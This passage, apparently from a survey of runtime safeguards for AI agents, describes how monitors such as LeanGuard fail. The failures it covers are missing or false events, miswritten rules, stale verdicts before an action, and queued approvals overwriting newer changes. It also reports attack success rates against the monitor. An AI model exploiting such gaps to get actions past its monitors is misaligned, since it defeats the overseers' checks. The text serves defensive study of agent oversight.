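Here $Q_{:r}$ is the saved opening, $C_{:r}$ is the opening of the new request, and $V$ is the range that the service finished writing. $\pi_h$ is the position where the model should continue according to the scheduler, and $\pi_d$ is the position where the graphics processor actually continues. In the failed runs the text matched, but the positions were 128 and 288, and half the range was unwritten. Removing the unwritten entries alone corrected the range but left the output corrupted, while resetting the position alone corrected the output but left unwritten entries in use. With both repairs, all ten calls named Beta.

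Comparing the output with that of a clean run would not have been a reliable check. In a control with no fault, the text differed from the reference after 30 tokens, only because the hardware had processed several requests together.

Zhang and colleagues also tested permissions that wait in a queue. One session asked for approval to write a file, and a second session changed the file before the write ran. The approval software checked the user, the path, the type of operation and whether anybody had revoked the permission, but not the file's version. In the one live run that reached this point, the old write erased the second session's change. The researchers then added a version check. In 300 constructed cases, it blocked all 160 outdated writes and allowed all 140 that were current or had fresh approval. As with other permission checks, the version check and the write have to be one atomic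 step.

### How a monitor can be wrong

A monitor's verdict depends on the events it receives. If the colleague's change is missing from the shop trace, the threshold stays Fresh after event 3, and the monitor allows the agent to overwrite the new value. If the first read is missing, the monitor refuses a write it should have allowed. LeanGuard's guarantee holds only if every call with consequences passes through LeanGuard, which doesn't examine what the agent writes to the customer. Some attacks needed only a harmful reply, and 30.2% of those succeeded with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it.

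Events can also arrive late or contain false information. LeanGuard relies on a record of whether the customer has confirmed an action, and in the τ²-bench tests a language model produced that record from the conversation. Sankar and colleagues reviewed the runs that still seemed to break company policy and found that some of the recorded confirmations were wrong. Checking a monitor against its own inputs won't reveal such errors. Zhang and colleagues' checking program agreed with the reference verdicts in all 42 test scenarios, but both were based on the same recorded events, so a recording error would have affected both equally.

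Rules are easy to get wrong. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools by keywords in their names, but the approval keyword "ack" also matched unrelated Slack tools. Correcting this and one similar error raised detection in AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. In the LeanGuard tests, 164 of the 1,702 stopped calls broke only rules that were stricter than the company policy behind them. The Lean proof could not have revealed this because it does not check the written rules against the policy.

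A correct verdict can be out of date by the time the action happens. LeanGuard decides from a snapshot of the company's database and then runs the tool, so the database can change in between. Sterling's meta-agent avoids this gap for its own records because it checks and commits in one step. But publishing a security flaw happens outside those records, and the maintainer might withdraw a faulty fix just after the meta-agent has approved publication.

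It can also be unclear whether an action succeeded. If no reply arrives, LeanGuard keeps the reservation, as Zhu and Wang's budget protocol does, so an agent can't issue the same refund twice. Someone still has to find out whether the customer received the first refund.
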